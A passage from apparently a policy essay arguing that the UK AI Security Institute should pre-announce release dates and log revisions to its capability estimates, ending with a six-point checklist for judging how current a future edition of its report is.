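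Announcing publication dates in advance would protect AISI from the suspicion that ministers time its releases to suit themselves, which it cannot otherwise disprove. Ministers have an interest in when bad news about AI appears. The prime minister's office released the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell on the day Burnham used it before a committee of MPs, which is not improper for a letter of advice. But if he could also choose when AISI published a new doubling time, critics would wonder whether he had held it back until it suited him. If the date were on a public calendar, any postponement would be visible and somebody would have to explain it.

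The strongest objection to fixed release dates is that they could delay warnings about dangerous findings. If testers discover in March that a model can break into hospitals, they should not wait for a June release to report it. AISI can publish regular scores on fixed dates and warnings immediately. Economic statisticians face fewer such emergencies, so AISI could not copy their timetable without changes.

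The rules on revisions would be easier to adopt. AISI could add a short note next to the old doubling time with the new one, the date and the reason for the revision. It could also recalculate the new estimate using the old method, so that readers could distinguish a change in the trend from the effect of a change in method.

### A checklist for the next edition

When a second edition appears, a reader can judge how current it is by looking for six things before reading any of the findings:

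1. **Data cut-off.** Find the release date of the newest model, which matters more than the date on the cover. In the first edition the two were about two months apart. Different chapters may have different cut-offs, and a survey may be older than the test scores beside it.
2. **Model coverage.** Check whether AISI lists the important models that it could not test, and whether it tested the released version or an earlier checkpoint. A flat line is weak evidence of a slowdown if the strongest model of the period is absent.
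3. **Test versions.** For each chart that continues an old one, AISI should say whether the tasks, token limits, scaffolds and number of attempts are the same. The main charts in the first edition used representative subsets of its full test suites, so even the same suite could produce a different line if AISI chose another subset. Where it changed a test, look for models that took both versions.
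4. **Revision log.** Old figures that have changed should appear next to the new ones, with reasons. If a doubling time is shorter than before, see whether AISI added new models, moved the starting date or changed the required success rate.
5. **Withdrawn claims.** AISI should say openly which statements from the first edition no longer hold, such as the one that models struggle with multi-stage cyber-attacks. It should also mark the results that it did not repeat, so that nobody mistakes silence on self-replication for confirmation of the old score.
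6. **Next date.** Look for a month in which the following edition will appear, or at least a rule for deciding when to publish it. Without one, readers can divide the age of the data by the latest doubling time and work out for themselves how many doublings the report may have missed.
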